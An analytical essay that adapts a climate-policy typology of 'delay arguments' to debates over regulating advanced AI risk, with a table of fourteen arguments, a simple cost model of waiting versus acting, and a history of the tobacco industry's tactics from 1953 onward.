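# A typology of arguments for delaying action on advanced AI risk

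## The climate research and what counts as an argument for delay

A person who argues for delay accepts that a problem is real but gives reasons for not acting on it yet, for doing less about it, or for leaving it to someone else. Social scientists have studied such arguments most closely in climate policy, where a 2020 paper sorted them into twelve types. Similar arguments appear in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers, company heads and officials accept that highly capable AI systems carry serious risks: criminals or terrorists could use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and developers could lose control of them. They disagree about which laws, company rules and international agreements should deal with those risks, and how soon.

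"Delay" is a confusing word in this debate because it can mean delaying AI development or delaying action on its risks. Some people want to delay development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, without halting training.

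Others want to delay the rules. In July 2025, dozens of European business leaders urged the European Commission, through the EU AI Champions Initiative, to put a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, before its key obligations took effect. People use "moratorium" for both kinds of delay. The 2023 letter used the word for a halt to training, while the National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) used "AI moratorium" for a halt to AI laws.

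A *slowdown* is a deliberate slowing of AI development. A *delay argument* is an argument for postponing, weakening or handing to others a specific measure against an AI risk, made without disputing the risk. The measure, such as a bill, a treaty or a testing requirement, is called the *named measure*, and an argument is a delay argument only in relation to one. *Denial* is the claim that the risk does not exist or is negligible.

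Because the term "delay argument" always refers to a particular measure, it covers some slightly odd cases. The measure can itself be a slowdown, so someone who accepts the risks but thinks a pause is premature is making a delay argument about the pause, even if they are campaigning for a safety law. Someone who opposes that law because they hope for a stricter one is also arguing for delay. Calling something a delay argument doesn't mean it is wrong, since some reasons for waiting are sound.

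### How Lamb and colleagues made their list

William Lamb's *A brief history of Discourses of Climate Delay* traces the climate list to 2019, when school pupils were striking over climate change. Lamb, a researcher, and some friends were irritated by politicians and commentators, often liberal ones, who assured everybody that they understood the science and then disparaged the policies meant to address climate change. According to The Nation's *Big Oil's Delay Tactics Are the New Climate Science Denialism*, Lamb, Giulio Mattioli and Julia Steinberger first compiled fossil fuel messaging that they kept seeing on social media, then asked academics in other fields to add what they had seen.

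Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, call their approach deductive. The ten authors drew up a first list from their expert judgement. They then refined its categories against a systematic review of written testimony on climate and clean energy bills in the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018, and against selected news and media content from Germany, the UK, Norway and the United States. The Climate and Development Lab at Brown University, where two of the ten authors worked, later published *Who's Delaying Climate Action in Massachusetts?* (2021), which covers 1,187 pieces of testimony from the same legislature and years.

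Examples chosen to illustrate a category cannot show how common it is. Lamb and his coauthors acknowledge that they cannot judge how often people use these arguments or who uses them, and that their analysis does not reveal the arguments' effects on climate politics. Lamb has since said that the paper went into the journal's commentary section because it contains no significant empirical research.

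The paper proposes that each discourse amounts to a "no" to at least one of four questions, which gives a way to sort them.

| Question | Discourse | What the speaker claims |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Individualism | Consumers should solve the problem through their own choices. |
| | Whataboutism | Others emit more, so they should go first. |
| | The "free rider" excuse | If we cut emissions, others will take advantage of us. |
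| Are transformative changes necessary? | Technological optimism | New technology will bring emissions down, so strict policy is unnecessary. |
| | Fossil fuel solutionism | The fossil fuel industry, with cleaner products, is part of the answer. |
| | All talk, little action | Our targets and past progress show that we are already leading. |
| | No sticks, just carrots | Voluntary measures are acceptable; taxes and restrictions are not. |
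| Is it desirable to act, given the costs? | Appeal to social justice | Climate policy will land on workers and poorer households. |
| | Appeal to well-being | Living standards depend on fossil fuels, and giving them up means hardship. |
| | Policy perfectionism | We must move very cautiously or lose public support. |
| Is it still possible to act? | Change is impossible | Politics, society or human nature rules out change on this scale. |
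| | Doomism | It is too late to prevent catastrophe, so we should adapt or accept it. |

Arguments about responsibility are easiest to see in pairs. A board member of a car manufacturer said that a carbon price might be a good idea in principle, so long as it also covered agriculture. The Irish Farmers' Association suggested that the first thing everyone could do was drive less carbon-intensive cars. Each had a fair point about the other, but if both had got their way, neither sector would have acted. Whataboutism is a claim about who caused the problem, while the related free rider excuse is a prediction about rivals, as when Donald Trump described the Paris climate agreement as a way for other countries to gain a financial advantage over the United States.

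Lamb and colleagues accept that technological optimism can be justified. They object to the claims that often accompany it, that a breakthrough is imminent or that market incentives alone will deliver it. Matt Hancock, then the UK health secretary, said that people need not fly less because electric planes were on the way. Lamb and colleagues suggest testing arguments about cost, rather than simply distrusting them, by asking whether a person who calls a climate policy unfair also counts the unfairness of doing nothing and the possible benefits of acting. Robert Jenrick, a UK Treasury minister, said an aviation tax would "hammer hard-working families", although Lamb and colleagues class it among the most progressive green taxes.

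People can argue for delay without being complacent. In the surrender group, for example, a doomist may think climate change is far more serious than the average campaigner does and still conclude that cutting emissions is pointless.

In practice people combine these arguments. The paper's example is the claim that population growth drives climate change. This claim treats emissions per person as fixed (change is impossible), shifts attention to countries with growing populations, usually poorer ones (whataboutism), and leaves out cheap immediate steps such as driving smaller cars.

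### Delay, denial and partial truth

Lamb and colleagues distinguish delay from three older kinds of attack: denial that the climate is changing or that humans are responsible; climate-impact scepticism, which accepts the warming but doubts the damage; and personal attacks on scientists. All three concern the science or the people who do it, and researchers had already studied them at length. Delay arguments concern policy, including what to do, how fast to do it and who bears the cost. Scientific evidence alone can't settle these questions. Temperature records can refute the claim that the planet is not warming, but they can't determine how a parliament should share the cost of decarbonising between drivers and farmers.

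Denial and delay are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020) gives an example of whataboutism from the Alternative for Germany group in the German parliament, which claimed that Germany's cuts could prevent at most 0.000653°C of warming. The same sentence calls the temperature rise "hypothetical". The argument is for delay but still contains some denial, and researchers who measure climate texts over time find a shift from denial towards delay.

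The line between denial and delay is harder to draw for AI, mainly because of the second category, doubt about impacts. A legislator might say that losing control of an AI system is a remote possibility and a bill against it can wait. Whether that is denial or delay depends on how remote the legislator thinks the possibility is, and speakers rarely give a number.

Lamb and his colleagues say that delay arguments contain partial truths and that people may use them in good faith. Lamb explains that without some truth the arguments probably would not work. The paper therefore needs a test for when a reasonable worry becomes an argument for delay, but the team is not entirely consistent about what that test is. The paper says that these arguments become delay when they misrepresent instead of clarifying, create adversity instead of consensus, or make action look impossible. Lamb's newspaper-style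 summary refers to statements with the "purpose, or effect" of limiting action. These are two different tests, since a sincere remark can have that effect. *Climate denial hasn't gone away*, the team's article in The Conversation, says that a genuine concern becomes a delay argument only when people use it to play down the scale of the problem or to obscure the need for immediate, radical cuts.

This last version depends on already knowing that immediate and radical cuts are needed. Climate researchers can defend that premise by pointing to the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement and the emissions that would breach them. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, and people who take the risks seriously still disagree about whether a given law would reduce them. A definition that requires misrepresentation would therefore assume the answer in the cases where it is disputed. It is safer to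 identify a delay argument first and then assess separately whether it is sound.

Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, turned the 2020 paper's twelve discourses into 48 survey items and gave them to a representative sample of 1,580 people in the United States. Beliefs in line with most of the discourses were widespread, and some were more closely associated with people's policy preferences than others. This kind of survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the preferences came first, since people who already dislike carbon taxes may be more easily persuaded by arguments against them.

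*The A-Z of excuses for not taking action on the climate* (Cass and co-authors, 2023) reports on interviews and workshops with people in Britain who use a lot of energy. The study found almost every kind of excuse it looked for except outright denial. Participants used delay arguments more in the workshops, which were explicitly about the need to cut high consumption, than in the interviews, where nobody challenged them about the environmental effects of how they lived. In the workshops they particularly argued that the UK is too small to matter, that it already leads the world, and that acting would put it at an economic disadvantage. The study is small and qualitative, but it fits the idea that people use these arguments when they face a demand to act. Hearings on a bill are the obvious place to look for this, and *State-level climate obstruction and discourses of climate delay* (2025)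 applies the list of delay arguments to public hearings on two Arizona bills, from 2020 and 2022.

### Well-meant delay and the problem of intent

The first published criticism came from Stern (2020), a sympathiser who had worked with three of the ten authors. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* accepted the catalogue but argued that advocates of climate action also cause delay, in three ways. They can insist on transformational change and so crowd out incremental steps, which are easier to achieve and more valuable the earlier they come, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. They can dismiss emissions targets as empty talk, even though investors, insurers and social movements can sometimes hold governments and companies to them. They can also concentrate on adapting to climate change, which competes with cutting emissions for money and may suggest that the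 danger has passed.

Stern found the first two in the 2020 paper itself, and the charge is hard to rebut. The second of the four questions asks whether transformative changes are necessary, so a person who honestly thinks that modest changes would do more good in the next ten years answers "no", and their view is listed as a delay tactic. Lamb and colleagues do leave some room for such views, since they call voluntary and restrictive policies complementary and object only to targets that lack concrete instruments. Whether small steps displace large ones is, as Stern says, an empirical question. His examples are also a good reason to judge whether an argument favors delay relative to a named measure. If that measure is a modest efficiency standard, a campaigner who will accept nothing short of a new energy system is arguing for delay.

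In 2023, Pflieger and De Pryck raised a more basic objection, arguing that a list of arguments means little without knowing who is speaking and in what setting. An oil-producing state may promote future technology to justify continued investment in fossil fuels, while a country already decarbonising may make the same argument as part of its plan. Social justice can likewise be used as an excuse for doing nothing or as a condition for doing a lot. They feared that a catch-all label would let people dismiss any criticism of climate policy as delay, and they noted that many of the paper's examples come from right-leaning politicians and vested interests in rich countries.

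Lamb has called the criticism about intent fair. He argues that he and his co-authors always meant the list as a contribution to research on organised opposition to climate policy, not as a guide to public deliberation. An appeal to social justice, he writes, comes across differently from an oil executive than from a community leader. That is reasonable, but the graphic, which people have turned into bingo cards and a quiz, does not include this restriction.

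A fuller answer came five years after the original. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, went through the articles that cite the 2020 paper or a related classification of climate claims, up to March 2024, kept those that analyse discourse about climate policy, and looked at how each one decided whether a speaker meant to mislead. Few discussed the matter openly. Most relied on one or more of three things about the speaker:

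- *Interest.* Would climate policy harm the speaker materially, or does the speaker have ties of employment, funding or personnel to those it would harm? Ideological commitments can count too.
- *Behaviour.* Do the speaker's votes, investments and private statements match the public ones? ExxonMobil discussed the causes and dangers of climate change internally while playing them down in public. The strongest evidence of all would be a written statement of intent to mislead, which is why researchers go looking through company archives.
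- *Track record.* Has the speaker denied climate change before, or worked with groups that did?

Lamb and Mattila add three of their own, which have less research behind them. Density is the number of separate objections a speaker raises instead of working through one carefully. They found no study that had measured it. Ambiguity is the failure to say whether action should happen at all, whereas a critic who wants a better policy can always name it. Professional context matters because politicians and public relations staff choose their words knowing the likely effect, and cannot plead ignorance as someone chatting with a neighbour can.

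They separate intent from motive. Motive is a speaker's inner reason for doing something, which nobody else can observe. Intent, in their usage, is an outsider's judgement, based on what the speaker does and says in context, about whether that person is misleading people on purpose. Because the evidence is indirect, they want the judgement expressed as a degree of confidence, such as "highly likely", "more likely" or "unlikely". Answering "yes" to several of the six questions leaves much less room for doubt than answering "yes" to one.

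This is better than guessing, but adding up the answers treats the questions as more independent than they are. An oil company's lobbyist will nearly always score on interest and professional context, whatever they argue. The behaviour question is partly about whether somebody acts in ways that "oppose climate action", which an entirely candid opponent also does. Lamb and Mattila call the exercise subjective and imprecise. With AI, interest is an especially weak signal on its own because it can point either way. Companies that sell AI have a financial reason to avoid rules, but Amodei also mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that the company wants rules that suit it.

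Lamb and Mattila treat intent as only one of three things to check, alongside facts and logic. Fact-checking can test whether electric airliners are about to arrive, but it cannot settle a disagreement about values. Analyzing an argument's logic brings out its hidden premises. This works well on a flat claim such as "carbon taxes do not work", but much less well on "the evidence that carbon taxes work is limited and uncertain", which may be true and still leave open what a government should do in the meantime. Lamb and Mattila also warn against using the word "delay" to shut down discussion, because affected people often have real grievances about how a policy works, and hearing them out can increase support for it.

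## Fourteen arguments for delay on AI risk, and when waiting is sound

Most of the climate list carries over to AI with small changes. Opponents of AI laws also say that other countries should go first, or that companies are already dealing with the problem. The main gap is that none of the twelve climate discourses is a call for more proof. Lamb and colleagues were describing people who accept the science, and by 2020 somebody who called the evidence for warming too thin did not accept it. But somebody who calls the evidence for loss-of-control risk from AI too thin may be accurately describing the state of the research.

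Nobody seems to have published an adaptation of the list to AI risk, so the fourteen arguments in the table below are a new adaptation. *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of “Sustainable AI”* (Jansen and Thorne, 2024) applies the phrase "discourses of delay" to AI, but it is about AI's environmental costs. In farming, for example, Jansen and Thorne argue that AI's promise to spread pesticides more efficiently gets in the way of real agricultural reform. Nobody has yet run a content analysis of the fourteen arguments, sorting texts into categories by fixed rules and counting the results, so it is unclear how often people use each one or whether two readers would sort the same speech in the same way.

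### Earlier lists of objections to AI risk

Earlier classifications mostly sort reasons for doubting that advanced AI is dangerous. In 2018, Seth Baum separated intellectual scepticism about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other goal. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adopted that distinction in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) and compiled 35 objections in six categories. The largest category holds 13 technical objections, such as the claims that superintelligence is impossible or that people can always switch a machine off. Most of these would make the risk negligible if they were right, so they belong with denial. A smaller group about priorities, which includes "Too Far" and "Something Else is More Important", comes closer to delay. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*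 (2025) later drew on these categories to write survey statements for AI experts.

Yampolskiy also quotes another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, on how technical audiences react when they first hear of AI risk. Some deny it and some propose an instant fix. Others deflect by accepting the problem but arguing against trying to solve it, on the grounds that it is unsolvable, that other things matter more or that it is best not to mention it. Deflection is close to what climate researchers call delay. Yampolskiy doesn't separate delay from denial, since his definition of denial includes people who accept the science but fail to act on it.

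Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent and want more research. They sort all the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". This scheme has no place for a correct objection. In 2015, for instance, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing specific safety mechanisms for general AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers have since published a great deal. That is a good answer to the claim that research was futile, but it doesn't show that a legislator in 2015 would have known what to put in a law.

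*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes a more useful approach by reconstructing three common arguments in their most plausible form and setting aside who made them and whether those people believed every step. Anyone can likewise apply the test questions in the table to an argument without first deciding whether the speaker is sincere.

In the closest published work to the table, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms by which AI companies bend regulation to their interests and 11 narratives used to justify this. They annotated 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, and found such narratives in 49. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Competitiveness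 appeared in 12. The claim that innovation should come first and regulation later was rare.

These counts are useful but rough. One news agency supplied 75 of the 100 articles, and the researchers drew the other 25 from a set they had picked because it concerned capture. Two annotators independently labelled the mechanisms in each article. They chose identical labels for only 21 articles and had no labels in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The scheme also treats every narrative as a justification for capture, so it would classify a small company's accurate complaint about a badly drafted rule the same way as a large company's invented one.

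### The fourteen arguments

Each argument needs a named measure before anybody can apply its question. The climate counterparts are approximate.

| Family | Argument | What the speaker claims | Nearest climate discourse | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for evidence | Not enough evidence | We do not know enough about the harm to justify this measure. | None of the twelve; closest to impact scepticism | What finding would be enough, and who is looking for it? |
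| | Too early to regulate | AI is changing so fast that rules written now will miss their target. | Policy perfectionism, loosely | Which part of the measure would go out of date, and what would mark the right time? |
| Someone else first | Other countries | If we act alone, rivals who do not act will overtake us. | The "free rider" excuse | Would the speaker accept the measure if rivals matched it, and is anyone asking them to? |
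| | Another level of government | A higher or lower authority should deal with this instead of us. | Whataboutism | Is that authority preparing a measure, and do existing rules stand until it arrives? |
| | Users, not developers | People who misuse AI cause the harm, so rules should fall on them. | Individualism | Could users prevent this harm with what they know and control? |
| | Other harms first | A different problem with AI deserves attention before this one. | Whataboutism, loosely | Do the two measures really compete for money, staff or legislative time? |
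| Small steps suffice | Voluntary measures | Companies can handle the risk themselves, so a law is unnecessary. | No sticks, just carrots | What happens to a company that declines or stops? |
| | Technology will solve it | Better safety techniques will remove the risk. | Technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism | Does the technique work yet, and what happens if it comes late? |
| | Promises without enforcement | Our existing commitments show that we are already acting. | All talk, little action | Who can check the promise, and what follows if someone breaks it? |
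| Action costs too much | Innovation and competitiveness | Rules will slow research and drive companies abroad. | Appeal to social justice, where it concerns jobs and prosperity | How large is the cost, and has the speaker set it against the harm? |
| | Lost benefits | Rules will hold back cures and other gains that people need. | Appeal to well-being | Would this measure delay those benefits, and by how long? |
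| | Only perfect rules | This measure has flaws, so we should wait for a better one. | Policy perfectionism | Can the speaker describe a better version, and would they support it? |
| It cannot be done | It cannot be stopped | AI will advance whatever anybody does. | Change is impossible | Does this measure depend on stopping AI? |
| | It is too late | The dangerous capabilities are already out in the world. | Doomism | What could the measure still prevent? |

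All fourteen arguments contain some truth. The free-rider argument, the claim that acting first only helps rivals who do not act, is strongest when a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, because a rule in one country then removes little of the danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines three of the argument's premises: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that deregulation makes a country more secure. It concludes that giving up oversight for speed fails on national security grounds, which are the grounds governments use to defend it. Leaving a measure to a higher level of government can be justified because one national rule is usually cheaper to follow than many local ones, and because national governments have intelligence agencies and expert staff that a state or city lacks. This justification disappears if the higher level has no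 plan to act.

Responsibility for AI harms is spread over many people, and it can be hard to trace a specific harm to one of them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes companies that use this when critics hold them to account, by calling themselves mere providers of tools or by presenting the AI system as answerable for its own outputs. The argument is fair for some harms, because a person who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email knows what they are doing. But users can't stop a developer from losing control of a model during training, so rules on users would not reach the people who could prevent that harm.

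People on both sides of the AI debate argue that other harms should come first. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks, whereas cigarette companies sowed doubt. Legislators have limited time, so he could be right that one subject crowds out another, but this is an empirical question that people often answer without looking at any data. Somebody who thinks extinction matters most can use the same argument to put off a law on discriminatory hiring software.

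Some people argue for voluntary measures over mandatory ones because they can be quicker to set up and easier to revise. How much voluntary measures achieve depends on who takes part. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. The companies that experts judged most responsible for a given risk were no more likely than others to mention it. The study compares this with early climate reporting, which was voluntary and patchy until common frameworks and then legal mandates followed. That history suggests voluntary disclosure is a reasonable first stage but doesn't justify refusing common frameworks or mandates later. Pointing to existing promises is a slightly different argument, since the speaker is describing a record rather than recommending a method. Governments do this as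 readily as companies.

Technical safety work is necessary, and an effective technique could do more than a law. But Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that some techniques that companies present as answers to public concerns, including encryption, synthetic data and alignment methods, also help companies influence how the law applies to them. The techniques may still work. Whether delay is sound depends on whether the technique already works at the scale the risk requires, and whether anyone has a plan in case it doesn't.

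Regulation can do damage. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that badly designed rules can suppress innovation, protect established companies and cost more than they are worth, while well-designed ones can stimulate innovation and give investors some predictability. It also cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation often serves the industry it regulates, because large companies organise more easily than a scattered public does. So a cost argument may be sound for some bills and not for others. A speaker who cannot say which clause causes the cost is objecting to regulation in general, and that objection would rule out every measure at any time.

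Lost benefits are a stronger argument for delay in AI policy than in climate policy. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas the people building AI are pursuing large benefits. People die when a useful medicine is delayed by a year. But few of the measures under discussion would cause such a delay. A requirement to report serious incidents, for example, has almost no effect on when a biologist can use a model, though a worldwide halt to training might have a large one.

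Campaigners who oppose a weak law in the hope of a stricter one are also asking for perfect rules. They worry that the weak law would use up the political will for a better one. This argument is most convincing when the better law has a sponsor and some votes.

The essay on climate and AI argues that action is more feasible on AI because fewer actors are involved. Climate change has billions of emitters, while a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two states matter for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists the usual reasons for thinking nothing can be done, including that it is practically impossible to persuade AI professors, let alone a large part of humanity. That objection has much less force against a disclosure rule for five companies than against a worldwide slowdown, which would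 need very broad agreement. The argument that it is too late also applies to some measures more than others. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, but a rule can still cover the next, more capable one.

As in climate policy, speakers often combine these arguments. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines a manifesto by accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and finds that they argue regulation is premature, harms innovation and threatens a country's position against its rivals. Those are three separate entries in the table, and answering one does not answer the other two.

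### Why AI needs the arguments about evidence

Experts have reached no consensus on AI risk comparable to the 97% agreement among scientists that climate campaigners could cite. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces most of the disagreement between experts to different forecasts and different views of cause and effect, which evidence might one day settle.

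The field's youth is only one reason for this. Warming follows from fairly simple physics, and thermometers already show it. The AI harms that people fear most have not happened, and predictions of them depend on theories about the behavior of much more capable systems. A legislator who says "we don't know enough" about those harms is often right, but that doesn't settle what to do in the meantime.

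An evidence threshold is how much proof of harm people demand before they adopt a measure. Setting one is reasonable, but somebody has to be able to meet it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends third-party assessment, drawing a lesson from energy companies that publicly played down the findings of their own climate research. The company that built a new AI model usually has the best evidence about it, so anyone who calls for more evidence while opposing outside testing is helping to withhold what they ask for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) links such calls to older industry campaigns, including the tobacco industry's.

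### When waiting is cheaper than acting

A small calculation shows when waiting is better than acting now. Suppose a law costs C and would completely prevent a harm H. The risk is real with probability p. If the legislature waits, it learns for certain whether the risk is real and passes the law only if it is, but by then a share f of the harm has become unavoidable.

Acting now costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the risk turns out not to be real, and C + fH if it does, so its expected cost is p(C + fH). Waiting is therefore cheaper when

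f < C(1 − p) / (pH).

If C = 10, H = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the limit is 9%. If waiting would make 2% of the harm unavoidable, the expected cost of waiting is 3, compared with 10 for acting at once, so the legislature should wait. The saving comes from the nine cases in ten where nobody needed the law.

The result is sensitive to p. For somebody who puts the chance at 50%, the limit falls to 1%, so at f = 2% they should act immediately. For somebody who puts it at 1%, the limit is 99%, and below 1% the law is not worth passing at all. Two honest people can therefore agree about the law, its cost and the size of the harm and still reach opposite conclusions about waiting. If the law would prevent only half of the harm, the limit doubles from 9% to 18%, which is the sound part of the argument that it is too early to regulate.

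All this assumes that the evidence arrives. Suppose instead that it arrives only with probability q, and that the legislature does nothing if it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting becomes

p[q(C + fH) + (1 − q)H].

With the same figures and f = 2%, the cost of waiting is 100 − 97q, which is below the law's cost of 10 only if q is above about 0.93. If the evidence has an even chance of arriving, waiting costs 51.5, about five times as much as the law.

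The reason is the rule for what to do when no evidence comes. In that case the legislature knows no more than it did at the start, so it is still worth paying 10 to remove a 10% chance of a harm of 1,000. A rule of "no action without proof" prevents this. Suppose instead that the legislature commits to pass the law at a fixed date unless the evidence has shown by then that the risk is not real. The expected cost of waiting is then 12 − 9q, and waiting is cheaper than acting now whenever q is above about 0.22. So a call to wait is far easier to defend if it comes with a deadline and a default of acting.

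The same figures can be used to value measures that produce evidence. If the default is to do nothing, each percentage point added to q, the chance of learning the truth, saves 0.97. A testing or disclosure requirement that costs 1 is worth adopting if it raises q by just over one point. People who think the evidence is too thin for a strict law therefore have a reason to support rules that gather evidence, and whether they do is a fair test of the argument.

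The figures are invented and the model leaves a lot out. In practice, evidence arrives gradually, nobody can measure p, and a law may cost more later if companies have built their business around its absence, or less if drafters have learned from other countries. The model is mainly useful for finding out what people disagree about. Someone who says that regulation kills innovation is claiming that C is large. Someone who says that it is too late is claiming that most of H is already unavoidable, and someone who says that AI cannot be stopped is in effect claiming that the law would prevent very little. Speakers can at least estimate each of these quantities, or admit that they haven't.

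Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody can undo the development and better information may come later. They showed that the irreversible option has an extra disadvantage, because choosing it gives up the chance to use that information. This holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. With AI, it is not obvious which option is irreversible. Releasing a dangerous model to the public is hard to undo, which favours early rules. But a licensing system that drives small competitors out of the market may also be hard to undo, and that is a reason to wait.

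Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to the technology itself in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns over time whether a new technology is dangerous, and gradual adoption is best. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. Their conclusion depends on how people learn. Joshua Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), shows that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption can be better, especially where they can reverse it. His result works well for harms that start small and become apparent early, such as biased lending decisions, but much less well for harms whose first clear sign is a catastrophe.

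### Weak arguments for acting at once

People who want immediate action can also argue badly, and the same questions expose their mistakes. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for a problem to appear with buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. An extinguisher is cheap, so almost any chance of fire justifies buying one. The analogy works for cheap measures such as incident reporting, but it leaves out the cost of a worldwide ban on training large models, which is what opponents of a ban most want to discuss.

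Yampolskiy writes that a sudden jump to superintelligence would be like global temperatures rising by 100 degrees in a week. If so, waiting is hopeless. But the comparison assumes the speed that sceptics dispute, and he says nobody knows what that speed will be. His advice to prepare for the worst case has a related weakness. Under the formula, a large enough H justifies acting at once on any measure with some effect, however costly, including measures that contradict each other. A very large harm is a good reason to look for a remedy, but anyone proposing one still has to explain how it would reduce the harm.

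In *Why They Disagree*, three speakers on the pessimistic side argue that AI safety failures are irreversible and allow no second chances. This is the most serious argument against waiting, because if the first sign of danger is the disaster itself, there is almost no chance of learning in time. Its strength depends on whether smaller failures would come first. Anyone making the argument should be able to say which warning signs they expect, or why they expect none.

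Deadlines need the same care. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners were wrong to turn 1.5°C into a cliff edge that the science had never described. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, they had to explain that they hadn't lost. Campaigners who say the world has two years to regulate AI should be asked, as sceptics are, what they will conclude if the date passes without incident.

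## Tobacco, 1953 to 2006

Cigarette companies have probably left a fuller record of how they fought regulation than any other industry, because lawsuits forced them to hand over their internal papers. For more than forty years they denied that anyone had shown smoking to cause disease. This was closer to denial than to delay, but they usually said more research would answer the question, which was also a reason to postpone regulation. As rules came closer, the companies added other reasons, and most of these have a counterpart among the fourteen AI arguments.

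### The call for more research

In December 1953 the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. A major medical journal had published strong evidence linking smoking with lung cancer in 1950, and the public was worried. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, whose first concern was that none of them should advertise its own cigarettes as safer than the others'. A company that sold a safer cigarette would have been admitting that ordinary ones were dangerous. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, filed when the companies appealed against the 2006 judgment, quotes the firm's planning memo, which ruled out any claim that filters, toasting or a longer butt made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

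On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They wrote that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They also wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that there was no proof that cigarettes were a cause. The first claim is denial, and the others belong to the argument that there is not enough evidence.

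The companies also promised research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of the public relations firm, persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research.

The companies had some reason to call for more research in 1954. Much of the evidence was statistical, and the government's own brief allows that they may have hoped further research would clear them. At trial they argued that the promises in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them. But they had already identified many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, and they never named a finding that would satisfy them. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 1970 the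 Tobacco Institute, the companies' joint publicity body, was still advertising in the *Washington Post* that the question remained open after 20 years of research. In 1997 the chief executive of Philip Morris's parent company said that if anyone showed a link with lung cancer he would probably shut the company down at once. He didn't describe the evidence that would show such a link, so he risked nothing by making the offer.

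The D.C. Circuit recounted in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009) that the trial evidence showed the tobacco companies' joint bodies paid for special projects to produce favourable results and friendly expert witnesses. The companies were asking for more time while spending money to keep the health effects of smoking unclear. Congress passed no law on smoking and health until 1965.

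### The 1965 warning and the arguments that followed

After the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, issued a rule that would have made cigarette packs and advertisements warn of death from cancer and other diseases. Industry witnesses told Congress that the case against smoking was unproven. AI policy researchers have compared this testimony with calls to wait for evidence about AI. Congress replaced the Commission's rule with a milder law, the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966, every pack carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law barred states from requiring any other health statement on the pack. Until July 1969, it also barred the states and the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements.

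Companies can't easily print fifty different packs, which is a good reason to have a single national label. But it doesn't justify a weak label, or Congress exempting advertisements, which are much easier to vary, from warnings.

In April 1964 the companies adopted a voluntary code that forbade advertising aimed at people under 21, and appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to administer it. When the four-year protection ran out, Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971 and strengthened the warning on packs. But it also barred states from regulating other cigarette advertising on health grounds.

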